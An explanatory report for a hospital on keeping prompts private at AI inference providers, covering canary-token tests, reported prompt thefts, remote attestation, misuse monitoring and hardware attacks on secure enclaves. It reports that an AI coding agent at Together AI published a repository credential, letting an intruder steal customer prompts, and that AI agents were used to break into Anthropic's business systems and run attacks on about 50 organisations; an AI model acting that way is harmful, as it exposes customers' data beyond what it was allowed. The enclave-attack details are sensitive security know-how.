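Some European governments want providers that are not subject to foreign law. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs the SecNumCloud certificate, which since 2022 has required a provider to have its seat in the EU and has limited non-European shareholders to 24% ownership individually and 39% together. Early drafts of an EU-wide certificate had similar rules at the top level, but a 2024 draft dropped them, and the EU had not adopted the scheme by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the European Commission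 published a framework for scoring the sovereignty of bidders for its own cloud contracts, but the framework doesn't bind hospitals.

The best-known order of this kind in AI came from a domestic case, the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new data lasted until 26 September. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without ZDR but, according to OpenAI, not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with ZDR. This is an advantage of ZDR, although a future order could be broader. The case also shows that a court can override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days.

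The hospital should probably choose a provider by nationality if its threat model includes a foreign government or a cutoff of service by one, because no contract lets a company ignore its own courts. A local provider is also easier to sue. But nationality is a poor guide to most other risks. A European company may rent American servers, or do enough business in the United States to fall under the CLOUD Act itself, and its own government can issue orders too. Alibaba Cloud tried to collect information from a customer's agent, and Anthropic's coding tool secretly checked its users' settings, so knowing whether a provider was Chinese or American did little to help customers predict covert collection. A hospital that rules out foreign providers may also end up with a weaker model or a less experienced security team. If the hospital is worried about stored letters, having the provider store nothing,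 or holding the only keys itself, helps against every government.

### The subcontractors' subcontractors

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Nobody has named the software vendors or the flaws.

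Anthropic confirmed the access but called it limited, and said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in their version, because Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a service that customers have to trust.

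If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its model servers held, which is what a hospital would most want to know. But some customers' personal data did get out, as Монахова's headline, *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic*, indicates. The vendors concerned may not appear on any list the hospital receives, because a sub-processor list covers companies that handle the hospital's data on its behalf, and a supplier of the provider's payroll or sales software usually doesn't.

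Competing providers can also share a supplier, which can give them a common weak point. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported in August that security incidents at the three laboratories involved one outside firm that tested their models. The report does not show that the firm held customers' prompts. A hospital that relies on two providers should compare their supplier lists and ask each provider about vendors missing from its list.

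### What paper can do

A good contract changes what happens after a failure. The provider has to tell the hospital about a breach of personal data without undue delay, and the hospital then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. Without that duty, the hospital might learn of the breach late or never. The contract also settles who pays, but commercial contracts often cap the amount. A cap of one year's fees may be far less than the harm to thousands of patients.

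In the earlier calculation about cheating, liability raises L, the provider's loss if it is caught. If L was a hundred times the gain from cheating and the contract doubles it, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The right to audit is meant to raise ε, the chance of detection. In practice, a single hospital rarely gets to inspect a large provider's servers and has to accept a SOC 2 report instead, so ε for secretly copying letters stays close to zero.

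Even a full inspection would cover only the software that was running that day. Suppose an engineer investigating a fault adds a line of code that writes every prompt to a debugging file. The processing agreement forbids this, and an auditor may have confirmed months earlier that a second engineer reviews every change. If the reviewer misses the line, the next discharge letter goes into the file, and nothing in the hospital's paperwork changes. To find out what happens to a particular letter, the hospital needs evidence from the running system, such as a planted secret that turns up where it shouldn't or a hardware-signed report of which program is running.

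## Testing with planted secrets whether providers keep prompts private

A canary token is a unique fake secret planted in data so that any use of it reveals who or what read the data. The hospital could test its provider by inventing a password, putting it in a single made-up discharge letter and sending the provider that letter to summarise. If someone later tries the password, they must have got it from that letter or a copy of it. The hospital doesn't need access to the provider's servers to do this.

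The tester needs to know when someone uses a planted secret. A web link works if it leads to a server the tester controls, which records when someone opens the link and from which network address. A login key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is better bait. The tester opens an empty account, creates a working key for it and turns on logging, so that Amazon records whatever a thief tries to do. The tester also notes which secret went into which prompt, along with the model, the route and the privacy settings, and can then trace any use of a secret to a single request.

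Some alarms are much stronger evidence than others. A provider's software may open a link for innocent reasons, such as reading a page the user asked about or checking it for malware, so a visit within seconds of the request means little. A visit days later means someone stored at least the link. Anyone who signs in to AWS with a planted key and looks for more passwords is almost certainly a thief.

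### Two million baited prompts

From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services. Moore (2026) reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*: break-ins at three providers, other thefts of prompts, and services that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. HD Moore is the company's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether systems can be broken into.

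The team also traced where prompts travelled, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). First, each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. Second, the team sent slightly broken requests. A router that gets an error from the company behind it often wraps that error in its own message, and the nested messages reveal the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

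The earliest of the three break-ins dates from mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. In the largest, the thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent in only one request to one provider. Dragos had sent all of these keys during a few short windows in late October, and the thieves got every request it sent in those windows. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, although nobody has confirmed the cause.

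In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. A ZDR promise covers only what the provider keeps after answering, so it doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they come in. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore as writing, "A privacy flag doesn’t help when the attacker is already inside." The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

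The attackers tried some of the planted keys within hours. They listed the account's storage, searched for more passwords, and tried to enable Amazon's hosted AI models and add their own users so they could return. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker seems to have had access to two providers' systems, because someone used secrets from both, almost immediately, from a single rented server. A hospital that split its requests between those two providers to reduce its risk would have exposed both halves to the same attacker.

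### Sellers who read the logs

Other leaks needed no break-in. One online marketplace for AI inference sends each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers listed models at the lowest price, then logged and read the requests they received, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person, on a Mac in France, manually entered passwords from two prompts to try to log in to servers as the administrator. The same machine later tested several of the planted AWS keys.

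Dragos had never sent one of those keys directly to the marketplace. It had sent the key through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling its customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, relays the finding that part of the cheap supply on such marketplaces runs on other people's stolen keys. This partly explains how these sellers could offer low prices, so an unusually low price should count against a seller, at least for anything confidential.

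### Links opened days later

Dragos also found that, from July to October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted links in over half of the test prompts that its models received. They did the same for about two-thirds of the requests marked as ZDR or "no data collection", so the marking evidently gave no protection. The same software also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the laboratory's models.

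The study did not name the laboratory, but Dragos later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. MiniMax then acknowledged that, to scan for threats, its security system had automatically opened links in requests that came through other companies. It said it had deleted the links, ended the practice, and found no evidence that full conversations had leaked. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, adds that MiniMax acknowledged saving the links before opening them, including links from requests that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR.

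A malware scan is a plausible reason for opening the links, but it fits less well with the delay. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the visits came 40 to 130 hours after the requests, too late for a scan to protect whoever had sent the prompt. A company might still scan links in batches to look for abuse. Either way, the software had to keep the links for days, which a ZDR customer would not expect.

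Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the secret link in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the rest must have come from a stored copy. The Hacker News and KBY Technologies take this to be a copy of the whole prompt, but a saved list of links would also explain it. The posting remains unexplained, though the person who posted the link may have been an employee looking into Dragos's complaint.

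The other observation is harder to explain as a malware scan. After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, a program on another company's cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only those in prompts to this laboratory's models. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu post or the download attempts.

The problem also occurred outside China. One large American provider, which Dragos did not name, was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

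### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, the router through which many customers reach these providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the company removed three providers from its platform, notified all potentially affected customers, and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offering of one model. The researchers had flagged some of the providers concerned, but OpenRouter included other endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations.

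The three providers OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Neither company has named its three or said that they match. OpenRouter may, for example, have removed a provider for passing requests on and kept one that had been breached but had fixed the problem.

OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, check network paths for forwarding to third parties, and ask for assurances before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint. It makes sense for a router to do this testing, since it can send far more test prompts than a single hospital can. For months, however, OpenRouter had applied the ZDR label to endpoints it had not tested in this way.

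On 21 November, Together AI, an American inference provider, disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that samples of its customers' prompts had been stolen. The company had collected the samples for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), an AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects included a credential for the repository in the code it published. Automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed the change, but an intruder had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples.

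The intruder searched the samples for passwords and keys and tested the ones that turned up, five of which were Dragos's canaries. The samples came mainly from requests made to three models on four days in June and July, and the company is still checking whether they contained real credentials or sensitive personal data. It says it believes the samples have since been deleted and has no reason to think they spread further. It has also made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents. Retaining less data would have helped in this case, because the intruder could steal only what the company had chosen to store.

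Together AI's disclosure makes the study more credible. Dragos sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but Together AI, which has the opposite interest, confirmed that a thief had used the planted keys. MiniMax's admission similarly supports the findings about the links. Phala, and NEAR AI in its *Security Incident Report* (2026), also disclosed break-ins that autumn at services that use isolated hardware.

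In a separate incident, attackers took AI chats from Fireworks AI, an inference provider that handled some AI requests for Notion, a popular application for notes and documents. Notion wrote to the affected customers on 9 November. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. Fireworks had promised in a zero data retention (ZDR) contract to keep no data, but Notion said it learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some.

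According to Fireworks's account, summarised by Cornelißen (2026) in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, the attack began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted development machines for Fireworks. A day later the attacker got from there into the machines. Some customers lost passwords, datasets and parts of model weights. To foresee this, a Notion user would have had to know about Fireworks and its cloud supplier, and that Fireworks was storing chats it had promised not to store.

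Fireworks also offers an account-wide ZDR setting. According to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), the setting is off by default and does not erase batch files uploaded earlier. It is unclear whether this is related to Notion's chats, but a customer with a ZDR clause in its contract should still check that the corresponding setting is on and delete old files itself.

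### Why the flag can stop at the first company

When the hospital marks a request as ZDR, it instructs the company that receives the request not to store it. A router can follow that instruction by choosing only among providers that have promised not to store prompts. But the chosen provider may buy the answer from another company instead of running the model itself. The provider would then send that company a new request under its own account and contract. The second company has made no promise to the hospital and may not know that the hospital exists. Whether it stores the text depends on its contract with the provider and on whether the provider passes the instruction along.

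Novita, another inference provider, said that a routing error had sent more requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service than customers had been led to expect, and that third parties may have read or stored them there. It gave no dates. Customers who had picked Novita to keep their prompts away from MiniMax had no way to notice, because the answers came from a MiniMax model either way.

Atlas Cloud, an American provider that had also been sending traffic to MiniMax, stopped doing so. It told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had submitted as compromised. Users can change a leaked password in a few minutes, but they can't undo the disclosure of information such as a patient's diagnosis.

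EU law gives the hospital rights over its provider's subcontractors, but those rights are hard to use against an intermediary that nobody disclosed. Suing an anonymous seller on a home internet connection would probably recover little.

According to Cornelißen, Dragos advises users to choose the provider behind the router themselves and to check whether turning on a privacy setting really changes where requests go. Dragos also recommends buying directly from the company that offers the model rather than through a reseller marketplace. Buying direct means fewer companies handle the prompts, but it would not have helped MiniMax's customers, because the company that made the model was opening the links. For a model with open weights, the hospital could instead use a host that runs the model on its own machines and confirms in writing that it forwards nothing.

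### How much silence is worth

Suppose the hospital sends n test prompts, each with its own secret, and hears nothing. What it can conclude depends on two numbers. Let q be the share of prompts that leak, and r the probability that whoever gets a leaked secret uses it in a way that sets off the alarm. A single prompt then raises an alarm with probability qr and stays silent with probability 1 − qr. If the prompts are independent, all n stay silent with probability (1 − qr)^n, so the chance of at least one alarm is

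1 − (1 − qr)^n

If one prompt in a hundred leaks and a thief tries one leaked secret in ten, qr is 0.001. With 3,000 prompts, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. In general, the tester needs roughly 3/(qr) prompts for a 95% chance, so if qr is one-tenth as large, the test takes ten times as many prompts.

The test measures only the product of q and r, which can be small for very different reasons:

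| Share of prompts that leak (q) | Chance that a thief uses a leaked secret (r) | Chance of an alarm in 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

After 3,000 silent prompts, the hospital can be fairly confident that qr is below 0.001. This does not show that few prompts leak, because a provider that leaked every letter to someone who tried one secret in 10,000 would still pass the test about three times out of four.

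The formula also assumes that the prompts leak independently, which was clearly false in the largest breach. The thieves took everything in a few short windows, and Dragos saw no sign of such theft at that provider the rest of the time. Suppose an intruder copies all traffic on one day of a 30-day month and uses 5% of the secrets in it. If the hospital sends its 3,000 test prompts on a single random day, it has a 1 in 30 chance of picking the day of the theft. If it sends 100 a day all month, 100 of them are stolen and the chance of an alarm is over 99%. A test spread over months is therefore much more useful than a large one before the contract is signed.

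The choice of bait affects r. AWS keys appeal to thieves who want free computing power, as the attackers in the Dragos study did. Someone who wants medical records might ignore a cloud key but phone a patient, so the hospital could also plant an invented patient with a phone number or email address that it monitors. The test letters should otherwise look like real ones, or a dishonest provider could recognise them and handle only those properly.

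An alarm proves that someone read the prompt but doesn't identify who. The leak could have happened on the doctor's computer, at the router or at a company unknown to the hospital. To find the source, the hospital can send similar prompts by different routes and compare the results. If secrets sent through one provider keep triggering alarms while those sent directly to another never do, the leak is probably at the first provider or something downstream of it.

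Canaries can also deter people who know about them. If one real request in a thousand carries a planted secret, a dishonest employee who tries every password in 100 stolen prompts has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one canary. In the earlier calculation, a tenth of that chance was enough to deter the provider. The employee may escape if nobody can trace the alarm to one person, but the provider then has a good reason to look for the culprit.

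These tests cannot detect someone who copies the text but never acts on the secrets in it. A provider that adds the letters to its training data has no reason to try a password or call an invented patient. Its r is zero, so sending two million prompts instead of one would not make detection more likely.

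## Hardware isolation and remote attestation

Hardware isolation is meant to stop a provider from copying the hospital's letters, including the silent copying that canaries miss. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the provider's administrators can't read the memory. Remote attestation gives the hospital a hardware-signed report of which software is running there, which the hospital can check before sending any letters.

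### One letter through a protected machine

The provider first starts a confidential virtual machine on a server. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host cannot access, so the server's operating system can read only scrambled data. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a trusted execution environment (TEE) also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and performance counters, which an administrator could otherwise use to watch or alter the program.

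As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and ending with the program that serves the model. A register in the hardware collects the hashes. Software cannot write a chosen value into this register. It can only extend the register, by joining the old value to the hash of the next component and hashing the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

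Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. If someone changes one byte of the operating system, the register's final value changes, and no later program can restore the expected one. Engineers call the final value a measurement.

The processor puts the measurement into a report and signs the report with a private key that the hardware protects. The chip maker has certified that this key belongs to a genuine chip, so anyone with the chip maker's public key can verify the signature. The report also includes a nonce, which is a random number that the hospital's software chose for this occasion, and a public key that the protected machine generated. The matching private key stays inside the machine.

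The hospital's software checks the signature first, because an ordinary server could imitate a protected one. It then looks for its nonce, which shows that the report is new. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a review in which the security firm Trail of Bits found that Meta's system for WhatsApp lacked this protection. An attacker who had once extracted a machine's private key could have used the old report to impersonate that machine indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the problem.

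Finally, the software compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, it encrypts the letter to the public key in the report. If it instead accepted a key sent separately, a dishonest host could pass along a genuine report with its own public key and then read the letter. The protected machine decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary. The host relays both messages but cannot read them.

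Some services that use a trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypt the user's connection on the provider's ordinary server, which then forwards the text to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this arrangement. The TEE can still protect the model, but the provider can read the text. A hospital should therefore ask exactly where its encrypted connection ends.

The hospital can also have someone else do part of the checking. Cohere sells an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models on machines dedicated to one customer. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, an Intel service compares the evidence from the machine with the expected measurements, and the customer's software checks Intel's result before sending anything. This is easier for the customer but adds Intel's service to the trusted computing base.

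A Cohere executive said that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at start-up. Even a fresh report, which shows which software the machine loaded, can't rule out that an intruder has since exploited a bug in that software.

### Bringing the graphics processor inside

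Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. Without further protection, the letter would travel from encrypted memory to the GPU in readable form.

Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode, in which the GPU and the confidential virtual machine set up an encrypted channel and the GPU decrypts the data only in its private memory. The GPU also produces its own attestation report, which has to be checked too. If a GPU has no such mode, the provider can attach it so that only the confidential virtual machine can reach it, but the data then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not airtight.

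The largest models are spread over many GPUs, and the links between the GPUs also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not cover these links in their 2025 paper. NVIDIA advertises encryption for them on its newer Blackwell chips.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran language models on the H100 with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode was less than 7% slower for most typical queries, and the difference nearly disappeared for larger models and longer texts. The GPU calculates about as fast in either mode, and most of the delay comes from moving data in and out. Larger models do more calculation for each byte they receive, so this delay is a smaller share of their total running time.

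Some of these researchers work for Phala, which sells protected inference. But Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a similar throughput loss of 4% to 8% on the same chip. At 7%, a summary that normally takes ten seconds would take 10.7. NVIDIA claims almost no loss for its own Blackwell chips.

Cohere charged no extra for the encrypted version at launch, according to Kerner. The supply of suitable machines may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI is still adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release of its own service.

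### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that the machine loaded the expected program. Attestation would correctly confirm the hash even if that program leaked every letter, so someone also has to establish what the program does.

This usually starts with published source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider an arrangement in which only the model's owner and the cloud company share the source. Those two could then check each other, but the hospital would have to take their word for what happens to its letters.

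Reading the source code isn't enough to verify what a machine runs, because the machine runs a compiled version of it. A dishonest employee, or an intruder on the computer that compiles the code, could add a few instructions that aren't in the published source. Trail of Bits rated this risk as high in its review of Meta's system and warned that changing one instruction might be enough to create a backdoor.

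With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file and can compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. This takes work because ordinary tools often insert things like the date and time. Every later step, such as packaging the program for the protected machine, must also be reproducible.

A provider could still publish a clean version for researchers and run a different one for selected customers. Public logs make this hard to hide. The provider adds the hash of every release to a log, and it can't quietly rewrite earlier entries because each new state of the log depends on them and other people keep copies. The customer's software refuses any machine whose measurement isn't in the log. The provider can still release a version with a backdoor, but doing so leaves a permanent public record of it. *How to hunt for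 Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that if the provider also logs its attestation reports, an auditor can later work out what ran on a particular day.

These protections depend on people examining the code, and few do. Several companies, including NEAR AI and Phala, build their protected services on software called dstack. Miller knows of only one professional audit of dstack, by zkSecurity in 2025, and of no bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers the services. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed the same weakness in the end-to-end encryption of Venice, a service that resells access to protected models. A hospital should ask whether the code is public, who has reviewed it, and which version they reviewed.

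### Hiding who sent the request

An attacker who has broken into one protected machine may want to direct a particular person's requests to it. This is much harder if the requests don't identify their sender to the system.

Several designs use Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that divides knowledge of who sent a request and what it says between two parties. The user's device encrypts the request and sends it to a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's network address but can't read the request. It removes the address and forwards the request to a gateway, which decrypts it and passes it to a server. Apple uses Cloudflare and Fastly as relay operators. If a relay operator and Apple pooled their information, they could identify a user and direct that user's requests to a compromised machine.

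There is also a legal reason to separate users' identities from their prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that any company that can see both together has an incentive to log them, and that courts may eventually compel it to.

A simple calculation shows how much random routing can help. If a share f of the machines is compromised and each of m requests goes to a random machine, the chance that at least one request reaches a compromised machine is

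1 − (1 − f)^m

If one machine in a thousand is bad, a person who asks ten questions has about a 1% chance of having any of them exposed. A hospital that sends 5,000 letters has a chance of over 99% of having at least one exposed, but it should expect to have only about five exposed. An attacker who could pick out the hospital's traffic, which relays are meant to prevent, might get all 5,000.

Small details can undo the anonymity. Trail of Bits found that a malicious server in Meta's system could give each user a different encryption key and then recognise users by their keys. The Oblivious HTTP standard requires protection against this. Apple publishes its keys in a public log, so such an attack would be visible. But Apple's fraud check passes along 8 bits of unspecified information when it issues a user's access token. These bits can sort users into at most 256 groups, and Apple processes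 them only inside the TEE.

Relays protect the hospital less than they protect a private user. The letter contains the patient's name unless the hospital removes it. Cohere also uses Oblivious HTTP, but each Model Vault serves a single customer, so its operator knows which organisation the requests come from.

### Who remains trusted in five designs

Users of these systems always have to trust somebody to keep their data private, even though companies often advertise that nobody, including the company itself, can read it. Whom users have to trust depends on the design.

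| Design | State | Who the user still trusts | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | Apple, for the chips and software; the relay companies, not to collude | Part of the source code, and public logs |
| Meta's Private Processing | In use since 2025 | The chip makers; Meta, for the compiled software; the relay operator | Two audit reports |
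| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | A paper from June 2025 | The cloud company and chip maker, for the hardware that signs reports | The source, if the builder chooses to open it |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Alpha test since November 2026 | The hardware makers; OpenAI, until outsiders have checked its software | A white paper; OpenAI says that independent verification is possible |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | On sale since September 2026 | Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, and Intel's checking service | The build process and, according to Cohere, the software inside the TEE |

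Apple has unusual control over its machines. It takes X-ray and optical scans of the circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and later scans a sample of the machines in use. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* judges Apple's system the furthest along because of this control and because researchers can test parts of the system. But Apple didn't have fully reproducible builds as of December 2025, so researchers could not confirm that the machines ran the published code. *OpenPcc* adds that other companies can't adopt the design because it depends on Apple's proprietary hardware.

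Meta buys the hardware that restricts it from outside chip makers, which makes that hardware somewhat independent of the company. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* says that no unauthorised person can change the code in the TEE, and that this lets Meta limit what happens to the data. But Meta decides which changes to authorise. Despite some progress, its builds were also not fully reproducible at the end of 2025, so users had to trust Meta about what it had compiled.

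Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper covers a more complicated case, in which the user, the model's owner and the cloud company all distrust one another. The cloud company still has to guarantee that the hardware measures software correctly and that nobody has stolen its signing key. The paper is a set of principles. Anthropic's newest privacy product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, takes a different approach and leaves the logs in the customer's own cloud account. It entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that only automated systems on the provider's side can read the logs but mentions no attestation, so a customer seems to depend on the provider's word for that limit.

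OpenAI is further along with isolated hardware. It introduced Private Inference on 29 September 2026, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of business customers. Faisal reports that there is no date for a general release, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) adds that OpenAI has not announced a price. A hospital that wants one of OpenAI's models can ask to join the test but should not rely on it yet.

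Of the five, Cohere's service is the only finished product that a hospital could buy for its own letters. Cohere gives a specific list of trusted components and acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is closed to inspection. It is less clear about its own software. Its documentation describes the software inside the TEE as open source, but at the launch Cohere said it still planned to open the full serving system. A customer should check which parts are public now.

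### Catching misuse without reading prompts

Providers have a reason to read prompts because some customers use models to commit fraud or break into computers, and staff need to see a conversation to judge whether it is an attack. Anthropic points out that criminals also steal the login details of honest companies, which is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. Its threat report for September 2026, which Pogorelec cites, documents an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

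One compromise is to run an automatic check inside the protected area. Meta does this for WhatsApp, where a model in a separate TEE checks whether message summaries comply with Meta's standards. The text never has to leave protected hardware, and attestation can in principle cover the checking program too.

Checking requests one at a time misses misuse that shows up only across many requests, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping logs from its most capable models. Detecting such misuse requires a system to retain some information about earlier requests, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers verification, rather than feasibility, the hard part.

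Private Safety Processing, the companion to Private Inference, is OpenAI's system for searching customer-held logs. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the logs itself under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's type and severity. Customers can investigate the alert in their own records and choose whether to share those records if they appeal.

That narrow signal limits how much can leak. If there are 16 types of alert and four levels of severity, each alert is one of 64 possible signals and carries at most 6 bits. A 3,000-character letter at 8 bits per character is 24,000 bits, so a dishonest program would need 4,000 alerts to leak it uncompressed. But the signal can still reveal something sensitive, such as that a particular clinic keeps asking about poisons.

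Withholding the text of conversations also makes it harder for the provider to tell when the detector is wrong. Suppose that ten of a million conversations belong to attacks, and that the detector catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand innocent conversations. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A human reviewer could dismiss many of the false alarms by reading the conversations. Without access to the text, OpenAI has to decide from the type and severity alone or wait for the customer to explain, which a hospital that treats overdoses might have to do often.

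Leaving the investigation to the customer works when an outsider has stolen its account or its own agent has misbehaved, but not when the customer is the attacker. With its signal, OpenAI can at least act against such a customer without seeing the conversation. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, so protection against malicious customers depends a good deal on which organisations Anthropic accepts.

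Publishing the detector's rules lets attackers practice until they can evade it, but keeping them secret means customers can't tell what the system is looking for, and the provider could widen the search from cyberattacks to anything else. A sensible compromise would be to keep the rules secret but publish the code that controls what may leave the TEE. Customers could then verify that only a short alert gets out, though not what triggers it.

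Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these technologies can improve both safety and privacy, but lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because every new version has a new hash. If a flaw needs fixing within the hour, outsiders may not have time to review the fix, but if the provider can skip review in an emergency, it could also do so to install a backdoor.

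Some providers may still want people to be able to review the worst cases of misuse. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that a small, vetted team might review serious misuse, such as threats to someone's life, in a future encrypted version of ChatGPT. Its newer system for businesses gives staff no access to flagged content, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* doubts that such exceptions would stay narrow and proposes that the protected system itself publish a verifiable count of how often staff use them. Customers could see from a rising count that staff were reading more conversations, but not whether staff had good reason to.

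## How hardware isolation has failed

When the hospital sends a letter to a TEE, it makes four assumptions: nobody can tamper with the server's memory, the host's software can't get around the isolation, the attestation report comes from the machine that will receive the letter, and the program inside handles the letter properly. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, researchers or attackers broke every one of these assumptions. Researchers carried out the chip and protocol attacks described below as demonstrations, but the break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI were real and came through errors in software and configuration.

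Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and TDX attestation still depends on an SGX program that Intel supplies.

### A circuit board in the memory slot

A server's memory modules sit in slots and exchange data with the processor over wires. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot and intercepts that traffic. Memory encryption should make this pointless, because only encrypted data cross the wires.

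Chuang, Seto and colleagues (October 2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker can learn a good deal from the scrambled data on a server's memory channel. Earlier work had put the cost of a setup for watching the channel at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the one channel they were watching. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

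The weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Suppose one block of memory holds only the test result from a patient's letter, positive or negative. Someone watching the wires sees one of two ciphertexts. If they can get a letter with a known result processed once, they learn which ciphertext means positive and can then read that block without the key. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plain text. It works when the data can take only a few values, because a dictionary of every possible letter would be too large to build.

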